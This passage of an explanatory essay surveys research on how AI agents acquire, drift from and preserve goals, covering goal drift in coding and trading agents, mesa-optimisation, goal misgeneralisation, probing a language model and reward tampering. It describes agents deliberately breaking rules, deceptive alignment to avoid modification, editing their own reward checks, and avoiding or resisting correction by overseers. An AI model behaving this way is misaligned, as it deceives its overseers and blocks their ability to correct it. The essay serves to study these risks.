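The wording of the prompt also affected drift. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't state that the agent had to use the whole budget, including shares it already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt stated this. Some of the measured drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In a second environment, where agents sorted patients in an emergency room, most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that the simpler task made recovery easier.

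Distraction doesn't explain every case. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment the rule put speed above security, and comments in the code argued for security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. A second model read the transcripts and judged that the agent had explicitly planned these violations. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, the agent hardly drifted. In the first experiment the agent did pursue one goal at the expense of another, but security was never a means to speed. The conflict was between an instruction and a value that the model probably acquired in training.

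A single drift score can't separate these cases. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the intention is missing from the text the model is working with, from *binding drift*, in which the intention is there but the model no longer connects it to the objects it concerns. Neither requires the agent to have acquired a new end. The trading experiments fit this description better than they fit the story of the man who came to love money, and the agents that named the right goal but kept the wrong shares look most like cases of binding drift.

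A better test for replacement would change which actions serve the supposed new end. After a long profit phase, the experimenters could make the agent's usual shares lose money and make others profitable. An agent that was copying its earlier behaviour would keep buying the old shares, while one that had adopted profit as an end would switch to the profitable ones, despite now being instructed to cut emissions.

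## Goals that are learned rather than written

Researchers need indirect tests like this one because no line of code in a language model contains its goal. A training program produces the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's outputs score well.

A designer could make the lamp robot in the same way. Its controller would be a neural network, a large formula whose weights determine how it turns sensor readings into actions. The designer writes a reward function that gives 1 when the lamp comes on. The training program lets the robot act and changes the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. When training ends, the designer installs the finished network in the robot without the reward function. From then on, the robot's actions depend only on the weights and the sensor readings. If the network represents a goal, the designer has to discover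 what it is.

### A planner inside the network

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what training shaped a system to do from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched for a shape that does so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. The hand-written lamp robot with a planner is therefore an optimiser, while the script that takes the key, unlocks the door and presses the switch is not.

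Training may produce a network that runs such a search, because planning can be a good way to earn reward. There are then two optimisers. The training program is the *base optimiser*, and it judges networks by the *base objective*, such as the reward for the lamp. The network is a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and it judges its own plans by a *mesa-objective*. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation like this:

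θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π_θ for the policy the network follows with those weights, and "arg max" for whatever gives the highest score. The first line scores the policy, not O_mesa, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions in training get the same score.

In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button during training always turns a lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A planner that values button presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, not the press, so the training record is enough to identify what earns the reward. But the training program compares the planners only by their behaviour, which is identical.

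Valuing button presses is *side-effect alignment*, because the light is a side effect of pressing the button. A planner that values a bright sensor reading would also light the lamp, but as a means to that reading. This is *instrumental alignment*, in which the designer's terminal goal is the robot's subgoal. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that values having dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as floors are the easiest source of dust, but it would also vacuum the soil out of a plant pot.

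A planner may behave well because it is mistaken. Hubinger's group imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It stops cleaning once it learns that the dirt still exists, so improving its world-model makes it less useful.

The paper also gives reasons why training might favour such substitutes. A network that values the right intermediate things doesn't have to work out at every step how they serve the base objective. If evolution had made people value only the spread of their genes, a child would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Simply disliking pain takes much less computation. These arguments are informal, and the paper acknowledges that no complete theory yet predicts when a mesa-objective will match the base objective.

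### Obeying the training objective as a means

The most worrying case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network satisfies the base objective only to avoid modification. In the example, an agent in a small grid gets reward for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B. The agent has five runs, and the training program can change it only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in training, the program changes its goal to A, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the last three runs.

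If *k* of *n* runs are for training, pretending gives *n* − *k* visits to B, while going there immediately gives one. Pretending therefore gives more visits only if at least two runs remain after training.

Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this. The agent's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights. The agent must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. An agent that cares only about the present run goes straight to B, and training corrects it.

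Such an agent represents the base objective in its world-model, as a fact about what training rewards, and not in its goal representation. More training can improve its knowledge of that fact without changing what it values. A test that measures only whether the agent goes to A would count it as a success. The paper presents deceptive alignment as hypothetical, and its argument assumes a network that plans and has a stable objective.

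### Habits shaped by reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) describes how reward changes an agent's weights during training, making the agent more likely to take certain actions in certain situations. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The agent doesn't need to represent or value reward for this to happen.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without the task being completed to having the task completed without getting reward. A lamp robot of this kind would choose a dark room with a reward over a lit room without one. He thinks training is unlikely to make reward an agent's main goal.

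A small calculation shows why. Suppose the robot is at the open door and can press the switch, wait, or hold a torch to the sensor that triggers the reward. The expected rewards are 0.9, 0 and 0.99. At first the robot presses the switch half the time and tries the torch once in a thousand times. Under a simple *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly, the average change in the robot's preference for an action *a* is proportional to

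π(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *r̄*)

where π(*a*) is the probability of the action, *r*(*a*) its expected reward and *r̄* the average reward under the present policy, here about 0.451. The change is 0.5 × 0.449 ≈ 0.22 for the switch and 0.001 × 0.539 ≈ 0.0005 for the torch. Training therefore strengthens the switch about 400 times as much, although the torch pays better. If the training room contains no torch, its higher reward never enters the calculation.

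The torch's preference still rises. With exact updates, unlimited training and some chance of trying every action, the torch would eventually become the preferred option. Turner accepts that learning methods can have such guarantees. Under those conditions, he writes, a learning algorithm could force its user to become a drug addict, since it would discover the high reward and steer towards it. He argues that agents in the real world can't try everything, because some actions would destroy them. His claim therefore concerns networks with limited experience, not the small planners with complete reward tables.

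Turner argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward as much as for reward itself. If the robot gets reward only when the lamp is lit, selection for reward is also selection for lighting lamps. This answers the common objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents that get a lot of it. But it doesn't show that the robot will come to want to light lamps rather than want reward. Turner points out that if an agent trains on many different tasks, reward may be what those tasks have in common, which could strengthen thoughts about reward more than thoughts about any single task. This exception could matter a great deal for language models, which train on a wide range of tasks.

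He also says he has not analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

Critics have replied that this leaves out the systems people now care about, and that language models cheat on tests because they do pursue reward. But the cheating that METR recorded would also be expected if earlier rewards had strengthened a habit of exploiting tests. Turner's definition suggests a better experiment, in which a model chooses between credit without a finished task and a finished task without credit, in a kind of situation where training had never rewarded either choice.

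Part of the disagreement comes from using "goal" in two senses. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes success metrics, which learning uses to adjust an agent, from target states, which the agent acts to bring about. Once training stops, only the target states still guide the agent, so "reward is the target" can be true of a training program but false of the network it produces. People keep learning while they act, so both kinds of goal operate in them at once.

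Under either account, the lamp robot may not pursue its reward. In a new room, a planner with an inner objective should look for a new route to that objective, while a collection of habits should respond to familiar features of the room, even if the responses no longer achieve anything useful.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) were the first to show experimentally that an agent can keep its abilities in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else.

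The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco's team then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, even though the reward function was correct throughout.

An agent that runs through a level sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) describes a later run in which an agent with the same kind of training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters and lava more often, and it kept moving right after passing the coin.

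In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with different ranges of coin positions. Training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But designers can only make this change if they know which accidental regularity to break. In a maze experiment by Langosco's group, the agent learned to collect a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in its training specified whether colour or shape mattered. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases.

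### One agent, two different substitutes

The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates value. They share much of their network and learn together. The critic's estimates help to train the actor but aren't used to choose its moves after training. Langosco's team compared these estimates for 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

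They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an actor that pursued high estimates would have stopped before it or come back. The reward function gave reward for reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the actor moved right, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

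Another of the group's experiments resembles the lamp robot's problem. An agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any extra key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

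The agent in this game picked up the substitute goal by itself. Unlike the designers in the cases of conflation, the game's designers hadn't mixed the value of keys into the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

These experiments show that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. They leave open whether the agents have goals in the stronger sense that Hubinger's group use. "Move right" may be a habit, or the agent may contain a planner that scores positions by how far right they are. The paper states that it doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

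The paper proposes a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed. An observer judges whether an agent's path is better explained by an attempt to reach one of many possible places or by a simple rule that responds to what is in front of the agent. For scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for one that wandered at random until it met a remembered route. The result depends on which goals and rules the observer allows, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. A large table listing the same moves would get the same result, so the method can't replace examining how the agent works inside.

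### Looking inside a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do both. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and wrote out some reasoning before choosing each move.

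Arghal's team generated ten grids for each combination of five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes. They ran the agent ten times on each grid. Every move in the open grids was optimal, meaning that it lay on a shortest route, compared with 66.6% of moves in the mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model's performance depended on the difficulty of the task rather than on incidental features such as whether the goal lay to the left.

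They also built three kinds of grid with a key:

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs that took the key | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a locked door blocks the way | opens the door | 100% | 100% |
| no door | none | 17% | 98.9% |
| two equally short routes, with a key on one | none | 67.3% | 71.4% |

In the grid without a door, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves were towards the key. With two routes, the agent succeeded in 75.5% of runs when Arghal's team removed the key, about four percentage points more than when they left it in. That difference could be chance. The evidence that the key attracted the agent is stronger, since the attraction appeared in both settings.

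Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it was trained on so much text about games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and included an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocked the path. The model's perfect score with the locked door therefore shows that it can follow a subgoal, but not that it derived the subgoal unaided. The same explanation could have drawn the model's attention to the key when there was no door.

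Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models take their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own, unlike organisms, which must keep themselves alive. The useless key does not fit easily with the claim that goals come from prompts, because the instruction was to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. But Heylighen also holds that models absorb human values from text, which could explain a learned interest in keys without any drive.

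### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. They then trained *probes*, which are small separate networks, to predict facts about the task from these numbers. One probe received the activations and the coordinates of a square, and was trained to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

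The probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids, so the information is present but not in a simple form. The probe found between 83% and 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. The decoded map is blurry, but the goal and the agent stand out more than the walls.

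Arghal's team then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense on this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid were optimal in the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, but the figure needs a comparison, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so even a map with the goal in the wrong place would make many bad moves look sensible. Over all moves, the model's choices also matched the decoded map less well than the true grid.

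Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once from the model's activations. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the model had reasoned, and in 66.5% using activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. For the first five moves together, the activations from before the reasoning did better, with 7.3% correct, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, an agent that has just moved right rarely moves left next, so some of the probe's advantage over random guessing may come from learning what routes usually look like.

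Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift during reasoning from a broad picture of the route to a focus on the next move. The decoded map's accuracy also fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used it, the team took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different place and inserted them into the current run. If the model relied on those activations, its move should have changed. They tried this in three layers, one at a time, and the move changed in none of 456 attempts. It changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer. That comes close to giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores a goal.

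The experiment therefore found parts of a world-model and traces of a plan, but no separate goal representation and no search over alternative plans. Representing the goal square's location is different from aiming for it, since a model instructed to avoid the square would also need to represent its location. One could give the model the same grids with instructions either to reach the square or to avoid it, and look for activations that differ between the two. If inserting those activations reversed the model's behaviour, that would be better evidence of a stored goal.

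Other researchers have also found signs of planning. Arghal and colleagues cite 2025 work in which language models chose later words before producing the ones in between, and work on a network that plans while playing the puzzle game Sokoban. These results make inner planning more plausible, but a network can prepare several steps ahead without valuing the final step for its own sake.

### Is any goal terminal by nature?

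These experiments are meant to find the goal that a system really has. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that goals divide neatly into instrumental and terminal ones, and he compares them to genes. A biologist might try to sort a plant's genes into instrumental ones, which help the plant reproduce, and terminal ones, which it passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll would look terminal, because they barely change while other genes evolve in ways that help to spread them. But they persist because they appeared early, and so many other genes now depend on them that replacing them would break too much.

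Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Over time these strategies become values themselves, and people find new strategies for achieving those. One can describe the resulting goals by which ones have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

Ngo's account fits a trained network better than a hand-written one, because training builds new behaviour on whatever the weights already do. In this account, gathering resources is also part of how new values form, whereas in a familiar picture of advanced AI, a system first gathers resources and later spends them on its terminal goal.

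One reply compares subgoals to a company's employees. The founders hire people for a purpose and can dismiss them when they no longer serve it, but some employees become difficult to dismiss and may eventually push the founders around. Ngo's comparison describes a loss of control that the founders would have prevented if they could, and it doesn't show that they should welcome it. A defender can answer that no company can hire people without giving them some influence over its culture, and that a new goal likewise gains some influence of its own.

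Another reply is that instrumental goals, unlike terminal ones, depend on beliefs, as in the penicillin example. Correcting a belief can't make someone stop liking chocolate if they like it for its taste. People also work for years in jobs they never come to love, and love some things the first time they try them. Both would be surprising if every means came to be valued for its own sake.

Reflection may also sharpen the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. A person who notices that they now pursue a means for its own sake can ask what it was for and give it up. Ngo partly anticipates this, since he thinks the distinction is mainly useful for describing people who have reshaped their goals to fit it. In his view, reflection creates the division, while his critics think it reveals one that was already there.

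Ngo's criteria and the test of beliefs measure different things. If hundreds of the lamp robot's routines relied on a charged battery, its programmers would find the goal "keep the battery charged" very hard to remove from the design. But if someone connected the robot to the mains, a planner that kept its links up to date would drop the goal immediately. A goal can therefore be deeply embedded and hard to replace but still be instrumental.

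The test of beliefs can be applied to learned goals by making a means useless and checking whether the agent still pursues it. The agent in the maze kept collecting keys when half of them had become useless. It may have valued keys for their own sake, or it may never have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, in which case it had no belief to correct. GPT-OSS-20B always took the key when a door blocked its way, but left it in 83% of runs when there was no door, so most but not all of its tendency to take the key depended on the key being useful.

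## Programs that can change their own goals

A programmer writes the goal of a simple program, and training shapes whatever goals a neural network has. A program that can edit its own code could also change its own goal. Some existing software already has bugs that could make this possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a player can run arbitrary code in some versions of Super Mario by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable game-playing program could in principle use that bug to set its own score.

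### Editing the check

Suppose the corridor has a terminal through which the lamp robot can rewrite its program. The program uses a single function, "the lamp is lit", both to score predicted outcomes and to check for success, and the robot stops as soon as the check returns "true". The robot could replace this function with one that returns "true" in every state. This would change the robot's goal as well as its success check, whereas holding a torch to the sensor only gives the existing check a false reading.

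After the edit, the robot would stop immediately and leave the lamp dark. The score of that plan depends on which function does the scoring:

| Plan | Scored by the present goal | Scored by the goal the robot would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| take the key and light the lamp | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| edit the function and stop | 0 | 1 |

The robot predicts the same future in both columns, a dark room and a function that returns "true". A planner that evaluates that future with its present function doesn't edit the code, while one that uses the future function does.

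A programmer could choose the future function by accident. Suppose the world-model includes the robot's own memory, so that the planner can predict the effects of edits. If the planner then reads the goal function from the simulated memory instead of the real one, the edit scores 1.

### Three ways to value an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this into a general result. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can choose any utility function at any time, and it keeps its goal by choosing the current function again. In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy directly.

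They compare three agents, which differ in the value Q that they give to an action *a* after a history *h*:

Hedonistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*_next(*h′*) + γ × V(*h′*, π)]

Ignorant: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*_now(*h′*) + γ × V_now(*h′*, π)]

Realistic: Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*u*_now(*h′*) + γ × V_now(*h′*, π_next)]

Here *h′* is the history after the action and the observation that follows it. The agent has the utility function *u*_now when it decides, and the action installs *u*_next. V is the value of everything that comes later. V_now scores those later steps with *u*_now, while the hedonistic agent's V scores each step with whatever function the agent has by then. The last symbol in each line is the policy the agent expects to follow. The ignorant agent expects to keep its present policy, π, whatever it does to its code, and the realistic agent expects to follow the policy that results from the edit,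 π_next.

The lamp robot could take the key and edit its function in the same step. Leaving out discounting and counting only the final state, the three agents would score the options like this:

| First step | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the key, keep the function | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| take the key, install "always true" | 1 | 0.729 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot makes the edit. In the full model, utilities lie between 0 and 1. A utility function that always returns 1 gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. No policy can score higher, so making this edit is always optimal for a hedonistic agent.

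Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". The agent then has no reason to play chess and only needs to prevent anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, survival becomes its only goal, and it could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. Everitt and colleagues don't work out when each outcome would happen.

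The ignorant robot expects to unlock the door whatever its code contains, so both options score 0.729 and it is indifferent to the edit. It may ruin its own goal by accident, which Everitt and colleagues compare to a Mars rover damaging its computer by driving into a rock. An agent is typically ignorant in this sense if its world-model leaves out the agent itself. A lamp planner that would refuse the torch could therefore still ruin its goal at the terminal.

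The realistic robot predicts that it would stop after the edit, and it scores the dark lamp by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent installs a policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some observation the agent considers possible. Installing that policy would then have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent would not have made the change.

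Hibbard had proved an earlier version, in which the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value. The newer theorem also covers modifications that leave expected value unchanged. A realistic agent may make these, for example by speeding up its code or installing a policy that acts badly in situations it will never reach. Its designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which is useful because a penalty would also discourage harmless improvements.

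Much of the result follows from the definitions. The paper judges agents by the original utility function, and the realistic agent is the one that maximises that function, so its success is, in the paper's words, "nearly tautological". The assumptions deserve more attention. The agent must know what each edit will do to it, and neither its utility function nor its predictions about observations may depend on the edits themselves. The theorem also shows only that the agent will keep its utility function, not that it will avoid tampering with the function's input. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Similarly, a realistic robot whose goal is a bright reading would keep that goal and pick up the torch.

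### Keeping a goal as a means

The realistic robot keeps its goal because a robot with a different goal is less likely to light the lamp. It doesn't value having the goal for its own sake, so keeping the goal is an instrumental goal that serves lighting the lamp.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all highly capable AI systems would reason this way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, restate his argument with the paperclip maximiser, which predicts that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Their theorems are about acquiring resources, so the formal support for goal preservation comes mainly from the work on realistic agents.

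In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this instrumental goal *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to terminal goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom considers it in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation, because software can copy itself or move to another machine. If a second lamp robot with the same goal and skills was ready to take over, the first would lose nothing if someone scrapped it, but it would lose a great deal if someone changed the goal in both.

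Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its terminal goals on purpose. One is *social signalling*, which matters when others can inspect an agent's goals. Suppose the caretaker will hand over the key only to a robot whose code includes the terminal goal of returning it. If the robot adds that goal, it is sure to get the key, and the lamp plan's probability of success rises from 0.729 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding the new goal therefore serves the robot's present one. Merely planning to return the key wouldn't satisfy the caretaker, because the robot might abandon that plan once the lamp was lit.

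Other people may also simply prefer an agent to have certain goals, and the agent may have reason to satisfy or frustrate that preference. An agent can have goals about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete that part. An agent that adopts a new world-model may also have to rewrite its goal in new terms so that the goal stays meaningful.

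Most of these exceptions violate an assumption behind the theorem about realistic agents. When the caretaker reads the robot's code and responds to it, what the robot observes depends on its edits. When an agent wants to be compassionate, its utility function depends on its edits. And the model leaves out the memory and computation that a utility function requires, however long it is. The exceptions may be common in practice, since people will probably inspect the goals of any powerful system they build. But in every exception the agent still judges each change by its current goals, so it has no reason to install "always true".

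People seem less attached to their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person might already value becoming someone who cares in this way, or might want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change of goals with it. In either case, the person's present values favour the change.

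### The timing objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can meet this standard and still abandon its goal, because an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take a required means to any goal it has. If the lamp robot deletes its goal at nine o'clock and leaves the lamp dark at ten, it isn't failing to serve any goal it has at ten.

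They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent might have a reason to keep a particular goal. But Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument is supposed to hold for almost any goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* answered with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it. The critic argued that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is necessary to get one.

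Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the *delay objection*. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will lack a necessary means later. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because by the time abandoning a goal could make an agent fail at it, the agent no longer has that goal. The critic responded that not taking a necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the agent has failed yet.

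The exception is hard to defend. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening, both sides would call her irrational, even though she would not fail to finish the wall until the second day. Losing the goal would also leave the wall unfinished. Southan and colleagues treat the two cases differently based on whether she still has the goal when the failure comes, but her decision on the first day is about the wall.

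Other commenters thought that the argument applied only to *myopic* agents, which score just the next state. One described an agent that wants paperclips and can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes its goal to cakes. A myopic agent is indifferent between the two, but an agent that counts the paperclips it will make over its whole life rejects the change, because it would make no more of them afterwards. Even a non-myopic agent can change its goal without loss if the new goal leads to the same actions, and the theorem about realistic agents allows for this.

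Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on myopia and doesn't predict what an AI will do. He agreed that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and so usually rational, and claimed only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He reasoned the same way about Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, drops the goal on Monday and refuses cake on Tuesday. A commenter counted the refusal as a failure, but Southan didn't, because it went against a goal she no longer had.

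A programmer has to turn Southan's way of counting into a score before a planner can use it, and there is more than one way to do so. Suppose the lamp robot counts only what happens while it has the goal. If it maximises expected successes, it keeps the goal, because keeping it scores 0.729 and dropping it scores 0. If it minimises expected failures, it drops the goal, because keeping it gives 0.271 expected failures and dropping it gives none. Southan would reject both versions, since he says that dropping a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything but need not satisfy anything either. His account then leaves open what the robot does, so the programmer has to decide.

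One commenter wrote the alternatives as formulas. An agent can maximise the expected sum of V_now(*s*ₜ), which scores every future state by the agent's present values, or of V_t(*s*ₜ), which scores each state by the values the agent will have at that time. The second agent, like the hedonistic agent, would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. The commenter knew of no satisfactory formula for an agent that neither protects its goals nor wants to change them.

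The commenter also argued that people care about their goals in the first way. Gandhi, for example, wanted to avoid murder, so he would have refused a pill that made him want to commit it. Today's AI systems seem to care in a similar way, to the extent that they care about anything, and it is unclear how to build useful ones that don't. Southan found this argument plausible but pointed out that it depends on assumptions about which systems people are likely to build. Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument is meant to apply even to a completely alien intelligence.

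The objection does show that intelligence alone doesn't ensure that an agent keeps its goal. A hedonistic agent can predict the results of its edits perfectly and still discard its goal. We can expect an agent to keep its goal only if it scores the future by its present goal and looks far enough ahead to see the effects of changing it.

### Robots that accept correction

Designers don't always want a robot to preserve its goal, because they may have given it the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues list goal preservation as a drawback of realistic agents for this reason. If a designer plans to improve the utility function as the agent learns, a realistic agent also has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

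Suppose the caretaker is asleep in the room with the lamp, and a colleague in the corridor wants to change the robot's goal to keeping the lamp dark. The short route to the key leads past the colleague. A detour avoids him but adds a step that works nine times in ten, so the lamp plan succeeds with probability 0.729 × 0.9 ≈ 0.656.

| Robot | Score of the short route | Score of the detour | What it does |
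|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 1 | 0.656 | seeks out the colleague, because a dark lamp is an easy goal |
| ignorant | 0.729 | 0.656 | takes the short route and accepts the change |
| realistic | 0 | 0.656 | avoids the colleague |

The ignorant robot was the one that might break its own code by accident. The same ignorance makes it the only robot here that neither seeks nor avoids correction.

The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues develops this idea for agents that maximise reward. It distinguishes two kinds of tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the function that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that function. Editing the check is an example. In *input tampering*, the function stays the same but receives misleading information, as in the example of the torch.

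To prevent the first kind, the agent can score its predictions with its present reward function, an idea that the paper traces to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Let Θₜ stand for the settings of the reward function at step *t*, and let *k* be the present step. The agent maximises the sum of R(*s*ₜ; Θ_k) over future steps, instead of the sum of R(*s*ₜ; Θₜ). One version of this agent, like the realistic robot, takes into account that a changed reward function will change its later actions. Another version plans as if it would always act on its present reward function.

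The paper compares designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two other squares, which switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

| Design | Behaviour in the grid |
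|---|---|
| maximises whatever reward it receives | sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| uses its present reward function and plans for changes to it | avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| uses its present reward function and ignores changes to it | neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and collects diamonds |
| learns the user's intended reward from the user | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
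| uses the reward function that a safe policy would have led to | predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that ignores changes has no reason to influence its reward function, provided that the function is *private* and *state-based*. A private function doesn't directly affect the world, as it would if other people read it. A state-based function rewards states of the world and not its own settings. These conditions exclude some of Bostrom's exceptions, including signalling. For the agent that plans for changes, the settings must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to learn something from the user's reaction.

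Ignoring changes also has a drawback, because the agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let people change it.

The last two designs in the table can plan for a correction without resisting it. The one that learns directly treats the intended reward as a fact about the user that its own actions can't change, so it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. But it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour depends on it. If that specification is wrong, the agent may treat a correct instruction as uninformative and ignore it. The agent may also value information so highly that it interrogates the user by force.

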